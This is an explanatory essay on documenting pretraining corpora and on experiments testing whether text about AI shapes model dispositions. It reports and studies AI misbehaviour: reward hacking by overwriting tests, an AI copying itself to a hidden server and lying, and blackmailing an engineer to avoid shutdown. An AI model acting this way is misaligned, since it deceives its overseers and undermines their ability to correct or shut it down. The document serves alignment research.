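# Why existing documentation of training corpora misses text relevant to AI alignment

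## What a corpus audit records and why

A large language model learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next word of existing text. The text it learns from at this stage is its pretraining corpus, which contains trillions of words, most of them copied from public web pages. No one could read a whole corpus of this size, as Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) say in *Dolma* of the one they built.

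A corpus audit is a study that measures and reports what a corpus contains or what its filters removed. Auditors count web addresses, dates, swear words, phone numbers and copied test questions. They work almost entirely on open corpora, because the developers of the leading commercial models publish little about their training text. They choose what to count based on their concerns at the time. The audits described below appeared between 2021 and 2023. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) later ran what they call the first controlled study of whether text about AI in a pretraining corpus changes how the resulting model behaves.

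### From web page to training text

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages that a foundation of the same name has gathered since 2007. Its crawler, a program that saves web pages automatically, starts from a list of addresses. Each full crawl produces a snapshot, and there were 97 snapshots by February 2024.

A saved page is HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page, so the next step is text extraction, in which a program removes the code and menus and keeps the prose. The choice of extractor affects the model's performance. Common Crawl supplies text that is already extracted, but Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that using either of two stricter extractors instead raised a small model's score on 22 tasks from 20.7 to above 24, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

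Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can happen at several points. Dolma's pipeline first removed extra copies of documents from the same web address, which cut 53.2% of documents. It then removed identical documents at different addresses, which were 14.9% of what remained. Finally, it removed repeated paragraphs, such as the byline under every article by one author.

Filtering removes text that the builders do not want. Some filters are rules. The rules for C4, an early and widely used corpus, discard any line that does not end in a punctuation mark, any page with fewer than five sentences, and any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Other filters are models that score each page, and the builder keeps the pages above a threshold. Li and colleagues, for example, kept the top tenth.

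In the mixing step, builders combine web text with other sources and decide how often the model will see each. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) planned three passes over Wikipedia for each pass over their web pages, because they rated Wikipedia as better text. Later results give this practice less support. When Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books, code and other sources to their best-filtered web text, the model's score fell from 31.1 to 29.9.

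Four corpora come up repeatedly in this literature. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019, cut down to 156 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The Pile is 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources, including filtered web pages, court opinions, medical papers, film subtitles and chat logs. Dolma holds three trillion tokens from six sources, with Common Crawl by far the largest. DCLM, or DataComp for Language Models, is a contest built around a raw pool of 240 trillion tokens, drawn from everything in Common Crawl before 2023. Entrants try to select the subset that trains the best model. The organisers' own selection came to 3.8 trillion tokens, under 2% of the pool.

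Corpus builders discard nearly all of the crawled web before training starts. Many of the labels that researchers now study, such as language, quality and toxicity scores, were first produced so that a program could decide which pages to drop. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an audit of C4, therefore recommends that builders document the text they exclude as well as the text they include and its origins.

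### Labels and their errors

A label is a value attached to a document, such as a crawl date, a topic or a toxicity score. A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories, each with its own list of permitted labels. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) use two categories in *Organize the Web*, topic and format, with 24 permitted labels in each. They write that their own paper would be labeled "Science & Technology" for topic and "Academic Writing" for format.

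A classifier assigns the labels. It can be as crude as a list of forbidden words, or it can be a language model, though running a very large one over billions of pages costs too much. Wettig and colleagues therefore had large models label samples of pages, then trained a model with 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reproduce those labels. This smaller model, called a distilled classifier, is cheap enough to run on a whole corpus, but it can repeat the mistakes of the models it was trained to copy.

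Precision and recall describe how well a classifier does. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages, 50 of which contain a phone number. The classifier flags 40 pages, and 30 of those contain one. Its precision is the share of flagged pages that belong to the category, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its recall is the share of pages in the category that it flagged, here 30 out of 50, or 60%.

Precision is much easier to check than recall, since it only requires looking at the flagged pages. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did this by hand in *What's In My Big Data?* for personal data in ten corpora, usually checking 100 matches of each type. In C4, 99% of the flagged email addresses were real, but only 56% of the flagged IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) were. In The Stack, a corpus of computer code, 9% of the flagged phone numbers were real. They gave no figure for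 recall, which they said was hard to estimate, because the misses are somewhere in the unflagged pages.

This gap gets worse as the category gets rarer. If one page in 10,000 shows an AI deceiving its makers, a random sample of 1,000 pages will contain none about nine times out of ten. An auditor who reads that whole sample will then learn almost nothing about what the classifier missed.

### The worries behind the labels

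Gao and colleagues said they documented the Pile to address ethical concerns about it and to make it normal for people who build corpora to engage with the AI ethics literature. They preferred to document troubling material rather than delete it, so that users could decide for themselves. Elazar and colleagues complained that developers train models without knowing "what ideas, topics, toxicity, or personal information" the text contains. Although ideas come first in that list, none of the study's sixteen analyses sorts text by the ideas in it.

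Each label in a corpus audit stems from a fairly specific worry. Audits label personal data because of privacy concerns. Models can reproduce personal details from their training text, and Elazar and colleagues point out that this exposes people even when the corpus stays private. Soldaini and colleagues were also about to publish their corpus, so they masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, or dropped pages that contained many of them.

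Toxicity labels are meant to help reduce offensive output. Soldaini and colleagues explain that builders filter hateful and sexual text to make the model less likely to generate similar text. They add that toxicity has no single definition, and that the label depends on the task and on who assigns it.

Benchmark overlap can invalidate a test. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models, and if the questions and answers are in the training text, a high score may show only that the model has memorised them. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the reference answers from several text-generation tests and found between 1.87% and 24.88% of them word for word, depending on the test.

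Audits count mentions of social groups out of concern about bias. Gao and colleagues recorded which words appear near terms for gender, religion and race, because a model may pick up associations from its text. Dodge and colleagues showed that a model pretrained on C4 linked "Jewish" with good qualities more often than "Arab", and that C4 itself had more positive words around "Jewish". They noted that they had not shown that the text caused the model's associations. Of the customary measurements, this one comes closest to the study of AI behaviour, because it is based on the idea that how a text portrays somebody can affect what a model does.

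The remaining records, quality and topic, are used to improve benchmark scores. Soldaini and colleagues warn against reading "quality" as a judgement on the writing, because they consider the filters' criteria inherently ideological. DCLM explicitly defines a good selection of text as one that produces a model that does well on 53 tasks, and human opinions about which pages were good were of limited help in finding it. Wettig and colleagues developed their topic and format labels partly so that people could see what is in a corpus. They then used the labels to find the mix of topics and formats that raises test results, and they describe better task performance as the typical goal of selecting training data.

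### Dispositions and the text that may change them

A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way across situations, for example to deceive its users or to accept correction from them. It differs from a capability, since a model may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely do so. Alignment is the effort to give AI systems dispositions that fit what people want from them. Tice and colleagues use a narrower term, "alignment prior", for the distribution of good and bad behaviour that a model that has only been pretrained draws on when someone has it play a particular character, such as an AI assistant.

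Alignment-relevant text is text that plausibly changes a model's dispositions, whether or not it mentions AI. The definition includes "plausibly" because the evidence is uneven, and it covers three kinds of text that are easy to confuse.

One kind of text that an audit records is AI discourse, which is writing that describes, predicts or dramatises AI systems and their behaviour. Tice and colleagues include texts ranging from fiction to technical papers on how AI systems scheme or cheat, and their experiments indicate that such writing can make a model more or less aligned. The features that seem to matter are the conduct a text shows and its stance, meaning whether it presents that conduct as good or bad, expected or surprising.

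A corpus audit also records text written in an AI's voice, such as chatbot transcripts and stories that an AI narrates. A model later trained to act as an assistant might well pick up habits from this text. Existing labels don't identify it, though some cover related text. Dodge and colleagues looked for machine-generated text in C4 and found patents that software had translated into English, which have no AI speaker. Li and colleagues trained the DCLM quality filter to pick out pages that resemble a set of instructions with answers, plus popular explanations from Reddit. Wettig and colleagues describe this reference set as mostly conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. A high quality score therefore means, in part, that a page reads like a chatbot's reply. It doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote the page, because a patient person on a help forum would score well too.

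The broadest kind, and the hardest to define, is text about human conduct that a model may imitate. Novels, court opinions and office emails often show people lying, confessing, obeying and refusing. The Pile contains the Enron emails, company messages that the US government collected during a criminal investigation. Gao and colleagues included them because the other sources lacked email. They labelled the source and checked it for profanity and author consent, but they did not assess whether each message shows somebody being candid or covering something up.

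The same paper discusses alignment at some length. It argues that a person can read something racist without becoming racist, so future models should learn to understand bad text without adopting it. The authors concede that the technology could not yet do this. They would still fix the model and consider cleaning the corpus the wrong place to start, which may be why they discussed alignment but did not create a label for it.

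Labels made for older concerns (privacy, offensive output, invalid tests, bias, benchmark scores) may also be useful for studying dispositions. Many of these labels already exist for very large collections, and new ones cost money. A topic label could reduce the amount of text to search, and the method of counting favourable and unfavourable words around the name of an ethnic group would work just as well on the word "AI". But reuse has a poor precedent. The list of obscene words used to filter C4 was originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues found that when it was applied to whole web pages, it also removed material on medicine and law.

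Two hypothetical short stories appear on the same website in the same year. In one, engineers decide to shut down an AI and it helps them do it. In the other, the AI copies itself to a hidden server and lies about it. The stories share a source, date, topic and format, and would probably get similar quality scores. Neither contains a slur, a phone number or a test question. But the AIs in them have nearly opposite dispositions, so a label useful for studying dispositions would have to distinguish the two stories.

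## Which kinds of text have been shown to change how a model behaves

A label that separates stories about cooperative AIs from stories about deceptive ones is worth adding only if training on such stories changes how a model behaves. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a March 2025 essay that a model that learns to predict many pages about AIs with bad goals may become more likely to act as though it had such goals. Tice and colleagues, who credit Turner, call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

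Models can apply what they learned in training even when the prompt doesn't mention it, as the hypothesis requires. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a case in which the training text included the sentences "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When told in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German.

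Something similar may have happened by accident at Anthropic. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, the company reported that an early version of a Claude 4 model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research. Anthropic thought the likely cause was that the model had trained on public transcripts from that research. Confirming this would require training a second model without those transcripts.

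Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical". Many misbehaviours that researchers now observe in models resemble ones people had already described online. These descriptions may have taught the models to misbehave. But the people who wrote them may also have predicted well, or researchers may mostly find the behaviour they look for.

### Documents about reward hacking

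Researchers can distinguish these explanations experimentally by changing the training text and then measuring behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request, for instance by replacing a programming test with one that always passes.

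Researchers had a Claude model write two sets of documents, one about an imaginary world where Claude often reward hacks and one about a world where it never does. The documents discuss the behaviour without showing examples of it. Both sets use words related to reward hacking about equally often, so an auditor who only counted words would have trouble telling them apart.

Researchers continued training several models on either documents in which Claude reward hacks or documents in which it doesn't. A large model that had reward hacked on 4.7% of test tasks did so on 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after training on the second. For Haiku, a smaller Claude model, the rate went from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and to 2.9% after the second. For two of the other models, the rate changed in the expected direction after only one of the sets.

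Since the vocabulary was similar, these opposite results suggest that how a text portrays an AI's conduct matters. The subject alone also had some effect. Hu and colleagues also checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they were chasing reward. In the large model, such reasoning rose from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and to 2.2% after training on those in which Claude never does. Hu and colleagues think the second rise occurred because some of those documents argue that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

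Post-training similar to what Anthropic gives its products reduced the most severe behavior, attempts to overwrite a programming test, to zero or close to it, though such attempts had been rare anyway (0.09% of cases). Milder effects, such as telling users what they want to hear about politics, persisted through some kinds of post-training but not others. In a further test, ordinary helpfulness training reduced reward-seeking to very low levels. When Hu and colleagues then rewarded the models for hacking, those that had trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. So a text may leave a tendency that stays hidden until later training brings it out. Hu and colleagues asked readers to treat all of these results as preliminary.

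The fullest critical reply is the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025). The group had a stake in the question because people had told it that *AI 2027*, its own scenario of an AI takeover, might help to cause one. It objected that Hu and colleagues had added their documents in a separate stage of training, which makes them far more prominent than the same pages would be in a web corpus. It also argued that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, and will do so increasingly. Claude, for example, behaves like the assistant that Anthropic trained and not like the Terminator. The group expects power-seeking to come mainly from rewarding models for success at hard tasks, regardless of the stories in the corpus, and added that any single text makes very little difference.

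### Pretraining with more and less text about AI

Tice and colleagues answered the objection about prominence by mixing documents into pretraining from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, then on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data. Each model cost about $35,000.

One of the four versions used the web text as it was, and another used the same text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one version and behaving well in the other.

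The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether the successor will be loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. A language model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of synthetic documents for each question in the first group but none for the textbook questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect extends beyond the scenarios in the documents.

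The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The last two columns are for the same models after post-training, with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
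| Unfiltered, plus misalignment documents | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Unfiltered, plus alignment documents | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The alignment documents had by far the largest effect. They worked just as well on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers. Most of the benefit remained after post-training on about two million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. However, the documents lowered the model's average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

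The effects of the misalignment documents are harder to explain. Spread throughout training, they raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points on the article questions and left it unchanged on the textbook questions. After post-training, that model behaved better than the one that had seen only ordinary web text. Timing seems to matter a lot. When Tice and colleagues held the misalignment documents back for a final billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic, misaligned answers rose to 74% on the article questions and 68% on the textbook ones. After post-training and with the same instruction, the article figure was still 43%, against 34% for the model without the documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but they admit that they have no clear explanation. A label on the documents alone would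 not have been enough to predict these results, because much the same documents helped or did harm depending on when the model saw them.

### What the filtering result leaves open

Only the filtered model provides evidence about text that people wrote for their own purposes, and its result is the hardest to interpret. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents. It removed a news report about a Pentagon ethics meeting and a podcast transcript that goes from an advertisement for a networking course to talk of genocidal conflict. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" triggered the filter most often.

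Removing stories about evil robots, research papers on deceptive AI, technology news and programming tutorials from the training data cut misaligned answers from 45% to 31%. Because these were all removed at once, any of them might have caused the drop, even the programming tutorials.

It is also unclear what the filtered model learned in their place. Its answers on a separate personality test moved towards chance, which Tice and colleagues read as a sign that it poorly understood how an AI system should behave. But random guessing on the two-choice questions would give 50%, so ignorance alone does not explain a figure of 31%.

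The comparison between the two sets of synthetic documents is cleaner, since both cover the same scenarios and differ in what the AI chooses to do. But the documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative, and the explanation may matter as much as the choice. Tice and colleagues also didn't separately vary whether the text approves of the AI's conduct. A disapproving report of an AI that lies might have a different effect from an admiring one, and this experiment wouldn't detect the difference. It therefore gives more support for labeling text by the AI's conduct than by the text's stance toward that conduct.

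The models were small, each condition had one training run, and the test measured only which of two answers a model chose. A model that picks the right answer may still act differently when it uses tools to carry out a long task.

### Tests closer to real use

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested for such a difference in a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same amount of their misalignment documents. A third copy skipped this stage. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

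On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. That order did not hold on other tests. On five of OpenAI's seven tests of conversation, the copy trained with alignment documents and the copy trained with misalignment documents scored about the same. The alignment copy did better on a test that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone, and the misalignment copy did better on a set of difficult situations that call for concern about human well-being. On agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks by itself, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

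Both sets of documents did seem to help a little in conversation, because both copies matched or beat the third on all seven tests. OpenAI's researchers suggest that any document about AI misbehaviour, whether the AI in it behaves well or badly, makes the subject more salient in the model, so that later training can instil good behaviour more efficiently.

If they are right, a stance label would add little to a topic label, since stories about treacherous and loyal AIs would have similar effects. But the evidence is thin. The third copy of the model received no extra documents, so the benefit might have come from training on 340 million more tokens of almost any text. Documents about an unrelated subject would have been a better control. OpenAI's researchers also mention that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, and so better behaved only during tests. And portrayal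 did matter on the questions closest to the documents, as Hu and colleagues also found. For now, it makes sense to label subject and portrayal separately so that researchers can test which one predicts behaviour.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed how easily later data can undo the effect of training on documents. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew. When the two rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

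They then repeated the experiment with 164 of those examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. The experiment used one artificial setting, mostly with a single training run for each condition, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods.

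A smaller experiment had a similar result. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on about 3,000 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The documents present animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account, without telling the model to care about animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison was uneven, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

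Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that documents can have a lasting effect. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a test where a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

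Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree because they trained their models differently after the documents. Anthropic next rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the documents, while OpenAI trained on mathematics and code. Baines and colleagues likewise found that documents help most when post-training already covers the behaviour fully.

According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic thinks Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail mainly because of internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues don't establish this. They show that adding good stories helps, which could be true even if the bad stories had no effect. Testing the claim would require removing the bad stories and training the model again. Kutasov and colleagues also identify a more ordinary failure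 in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations where the model had no tools. They think this left it to fall back on expectations from pretraining when it had to act by itself.

### Stories, examples and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues found that even 14 million tokens of stories reduced misbehaviour significantly. The stories weren't about blackmail. Many stories in a later, larger set were about ordinary difficult conversations, and narrated what the AI was thinking and how it kept its composure. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which of these features mattered, and say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

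Tice and colleagues found a much weaker effect from fiction. They added AI companions to out-of-copyright novels, including a cheerful and steadfast one in *Huckleberry Finn*, and used more than 800 million tokens of the result in midtraining. This changed the model's behaviour far less than their usual documents did. They point out that much of the text in fiction is scenery and plot, and that a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a novel to a very different setting. Their usual documents also resembled the test questions much more closely. The two teams used different stories, models and tests, so it is too early to give fiction as a category a high or low weight.

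Documents that show an AI behaving in a certain way appear to change a model's behaviour more than documents that only describe AIs as behaving that way. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the worked examples, so the model could learn them only from documents. The documents raised compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when they replaced the documents that showed an AI applying the two clauses with general descriptions of AIs that obey them. Demonstrations are not strictly necessary, though, since Hu and colleagues had changed behaviour with descriptions alone.

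Text that explains an AI's good conduct may improve a model's behaviour more than text that only shows it. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines to do something unethical, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. These were chat transcripts, not web pages, so the results are only indirect evidence about pretraining corpora. But they suggest that documentation should record whether a text explains why an AI acted as it did, which a label for good or bad conduct would leave out.

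### Text that does not mention AI

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful material begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues hoped alignment documents might protect against it. They further trained each of their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining condition consistently did better than the others. After training on the financial advice, the model that had previously trained on alignment documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

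That result was a failure for alignment pretraining, but also clear evidence that text can change a model's dispositions without being about AI. However, the advice was written as an assistant's replies to users, and the models were trained on it after pretraining. Similar advice scattered through billions of web pages might not have this effect.

In an interview by Qureshi (2026), the AI researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on a person's harmless-looking preferences, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer. Together, the preferences matched Adolf Hitler's, and the model began to identify as Hitler. The data would have passed even a thorough safety audit. A label describes one document at a time, so it would miss a pattern that exists only across many documents.

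None of these experiments directly tested ordinary writing about human conduct, the broadest kind of alignment-relevant text, because none varied how often a pretraining corpus shows people lying, confessing or keeping promises.

### Strength of the evidence by type of text

In this table, "strong" means that researchers changed the text under controlled conditions and saw a large effect on behaviour.

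| Type of text | Tested or reported by | Causal evidence that it changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents in which an AI faces a dilemma and behaves well | Tice and colleagues; OpenAI | Strong on similar questions; weak on realistic tasks |
| Synthetic documents in which an AI faces a dilemma and behaves badly | Tice and colleagues; OpenAI | Moderate before post-training; afterwards the effect can be harmful, helpful or absent |
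| Descriptions of how a named model behaves, without examples | Hu and colleagues | Moderate but preliminary; post-training removes most of the effect |
| Statements of an AI's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs | Kutasov and colleagues | Strong in one company's tests; the contribution of each feature is unknown |
| Fiction about good AIs, by itself | Kutasov and colleagues; Tice and colleagues | Mixed |
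| Existing web text about AI, taken as a whole | Tice and colleagues | Moderate for the whole; none for any one kind of text within it |
| Published transcripts of a deceptive AI | Anthropic | Observation only |
| Harmful advice in an assistant's voice | Tice and colleagues | Strong when added after pretraining; untested within a web corpus |
| Ordinary writing about human conduct | None of these studies | No direct test |

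## Counting words, sources and dates

The strongest results so far come from documents that researchers wrote for their own experiments. To find out how much similar text a corpus already contains, an auditor would normally start by counting how often a phrase occurs and checking which websites supplied the pages and when the crawler saved them. These checks take little computation and work on corpora too large for anyone to read. But they don't show how a text portrays an AI's conduct, which the experiments suggest also affects a model's dispositions.

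### How the counting tools work

Elazar and colleagues built a set of tools, What's In My Big Data (WIMBD), for their audit of the same name. They ran the tools on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes, using one rented computer with 224 processors.

The simplest tool produces exact counts using map-reduce. A program splits the corpus into chunks and gives them to different processors. Each processor extracts the item of interest from every document in its chunk (the example in WIMBD's documentation is the website name in a page's address) and keeps a tally. The program then adds the tallies together. Every distinct item needs its own place in memory, which is practical for document lengths or for websites, of which C4 has 15.7 million.

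Keeping a separate count for every phrase is impractical when the phrases are long, because there are too many different ones. Finding duplicate documents is similarly demanding, since holding all of C4 in memory to compare its documents would take over 800 GB. For both tasks, Elazar and colleagues use compressed counts, which rely on a hash function. This is a fixed calculation that turns any piece of text into a number within a set range. The program keeps one counter for each possible number. For each ten-word phrase in the corpus, it calculates the phrase's number and adds one to that counter. It stores the phrase itself only if the phrase is among the most common so far.

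Sometimes two phrases produce the same number, which is called a collision. If one occurs 300 times and the other five times, their shared counter reaches 305, and the program may report 305 for either. The reported counts of common phrases are therefore upper bounds. A bigger table of counters makes collisions rarer but uses more memory.

Collisions have the opposite effect on estimates of how many different words a corpus contains. The program counts how many counters have been reached by at least one word, so two words that collide count as one. For The Stack, the corpus of computer code, this gave 4,294,966,820 different words. That is 476 short of 2³², a common size for such a table, so the table was probably nearly full and the true number higher. The duplicate counts look much more reliable. Elazar and colleagues repeated them with a different version of the hash function, and none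 of more than seven billion results changed.

The other main tool is search, which uses the search engine Elasticsearch. Elasticsearch builds an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much like the index of a book. A researcher can look up a phrase or combine conditions, such as "robot" and "obey" but not "vacuum". A search returns the matching documents as well as a count, so the researcher can read them.

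Searching a corpus costs more than counting its contents, because the index can take days to build and then has to stay online. Dodge and colleagues planned to host their search index of C4 only until the end of 2021. WIMBD's *Corpora* page offers researchers individual access to indexes of C4, Dolma and two other corpora, but not the Pile, for legal reasons. Elazar and colleagues estimate that all their analyses of C4 took about 47 hours and cost $443, excluding search engine hosting. Tallying C4's websites took under six minutes and cost about a dollar.

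### The sixteen analyses

Elazar and colleagues sort their analyses into four groups.

| Group | Analyses | Do they describe the meaning of a text? |
|---|---|---|
| Data statistics | Summary statistics (such as number of documents and tokens); website domains; address schemes (http or https); address suffixes (such as .com); dates; hosting countries; languages | No |
| Data quality | Most and least common phrases; duplicates; document lengths | No, though a common phrase may hint at a subject |
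| Community and society | Benchmark overlap; personal data; toxic language; sentiment around words for social groups | Toxic language and sentiment do in part; the other two do not |
| Comparisons between corpora | Similarity of vocabulary; shared documents | No |

Only two of the sixteen come close to examining what the text means, and neither is about AI. The top entries in the lists of common phrases are mostly junk text. A string of ten question marks occurs nine million times in C4. In OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl, the most duplicated document is a notice that users must register before they can log in, which appears 1.8 million times.

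Duplicate counts could be more useful for studying models' dispositions than they seem. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA models, are duplicates. If 500 websites copy the same story about a treacherous AI, a model may train on it 500 times unless the corpus builders remove the copies. An auditor who labels each distinct story once would then badly underestimate that story's share of the training text.

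### Where the text in C4 came from

Dodge and colleagues had earlier audited C4's sources, dates and contents. The website that contributed the most text was patents.google.com, and another patent site was in the top ten. Wikipedia, several newspapers, scientific publishers and a site that gives stock-market advice also ranked highly. American military websites supplied about 34 million tokens. Few of the largest sources were among the most visited websites, so a site's popularity is a poor guide to how much of its text is used in training.

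The machine-translated patents mentioned earlier come from the Google site. More than 10% of its patents in C4 are from offices that require a language other than English. This is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, since some offices also accept translations from applicants. Software converted many older patents from scans to text, with predictable spelling mistakes. The source label helped the auditors find this machine-generated text because they knew how this particular site produces its pages.

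They also estimated where pages came from by locating the computers that host them. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. But many websites are hosted abroad, so the host's country may not be the author's.

Elazar and colleagues extended the source counts to other corpora. In C4, no website supplies as much as 0.05% of the documents. In the English part of mC4, a later and much larger relative of C4, over 5% of the documents come from google.com. In RedPajama, more than 12% come from arxiv.org, where scientists post papers.

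The 12% is probably a share of the text in RedPajama's documents that have a web address, rather than a share of all its documents. RedPajama has 930 million documents, so 12% of them would be over 110 million papers, and the site held fewer than three million at the time. The accompanying chart counts tokens, and scientific papers are long. The calculation also seems to leave out much of the corpus, because Elazar and colleagues could count only documents with a web address, and these cover almost exactly as many websites as C4 does.

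The choice of unit can change the ranking as well. C4's largest source is the *New York Times* by pages, but Google's patent site by tokens. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) gives a more extreme case from a corpus of web PDFs. Common Crawl had cut 23% of these files short because they exceeded its size limit, and those files held 63% of the text. Counting documents would give a forum comment about a chatbot the same weight as a novel narrated by one. Tokens are a better measure of how much text a model is trained on, though not necessarily of how much each text affects it.

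### Why a list of top websites misses most AI discourse

No site supplies as much as 0.05% of C4's pages, so the ten largest together supply less than 0.5%. The median website contributes 964 tokens, about the length of a short article. The site at the 99th percentile contributes 137,117 tokens, about the length of a long novel. An auditor who studied every well-known site on the list would therefore see almost none of the corpus.

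AI discourse is much more common than that. Tice and colleagues' keyword filter removed 9.3% of their pretraining documents. If it would catch a similar share of C4, the ten largest websites in C4 could supply at most about a twentieth of the pages caught, even if every page on those sites mentioned AI. The comparison is rough, because the corpora differ and the filter also caught technical pages unrelated to an AI's conduct, but ten sites would clearly be a bad sample of AI discourse.

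A website's name may also reveal little about its text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists blogspot.com, wordpress.org and fandom.com among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl. Blogspot hosts blogs on any subject. Fandom hosts encyclopaedias that fans write about fictional worlds, so an article on a murderous robot may share a domain with one on a cartoon dog.

Source labels work better when a certain kind of text is concentrated on a few known sites. Researchers who worry about deceptive AI publish much of their work on the forum LessWrong, so searching for its address quickly finds a lot of such writing. A source can also indicate, to some extent, how a text portrays its subject. Dodge and colleagues found that the gap in positive language between "Jewish" and "Arab" was 7.5 percentage points in C4 as a whole, 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and zero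 in articles from Al Jazeera. Portrayals of AI may well vary by source too, with software companies and horror writers at opposite ends. Source labels would still miss the millions of sites too small to measure separately.

Counts miss text that was never collected. Common Crawl does not save pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Source counts therefore describe a corpus but are weak evidence about what people write online. If a corpus contains few conversations in which users describe being misled by a chatbot, such conversations may have taken place on private or closed sites.

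### What a search for "HAL 9000" can establish

HAL 9000 is the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An auditor could search an indexed corpus for its name to count and identify the documents that contain that exact phrase. With the documents' web addresses and dates, the auditor could also see which websites mention HAL most and whether mentions became more common. If the search found nothing, the auditor could be fairly confident that the name was absent.

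The search would not show how those documents portray HAL. Suppose it returns a plot summary, a review praising the actor's voice, an essay warning that real AI systems could behave the same way, and an advertisement for a HAL doorbell. Each adds one to the count. Only the summary and the essay describe the computer's conduct, and only the essay presents it as something real machines might do.

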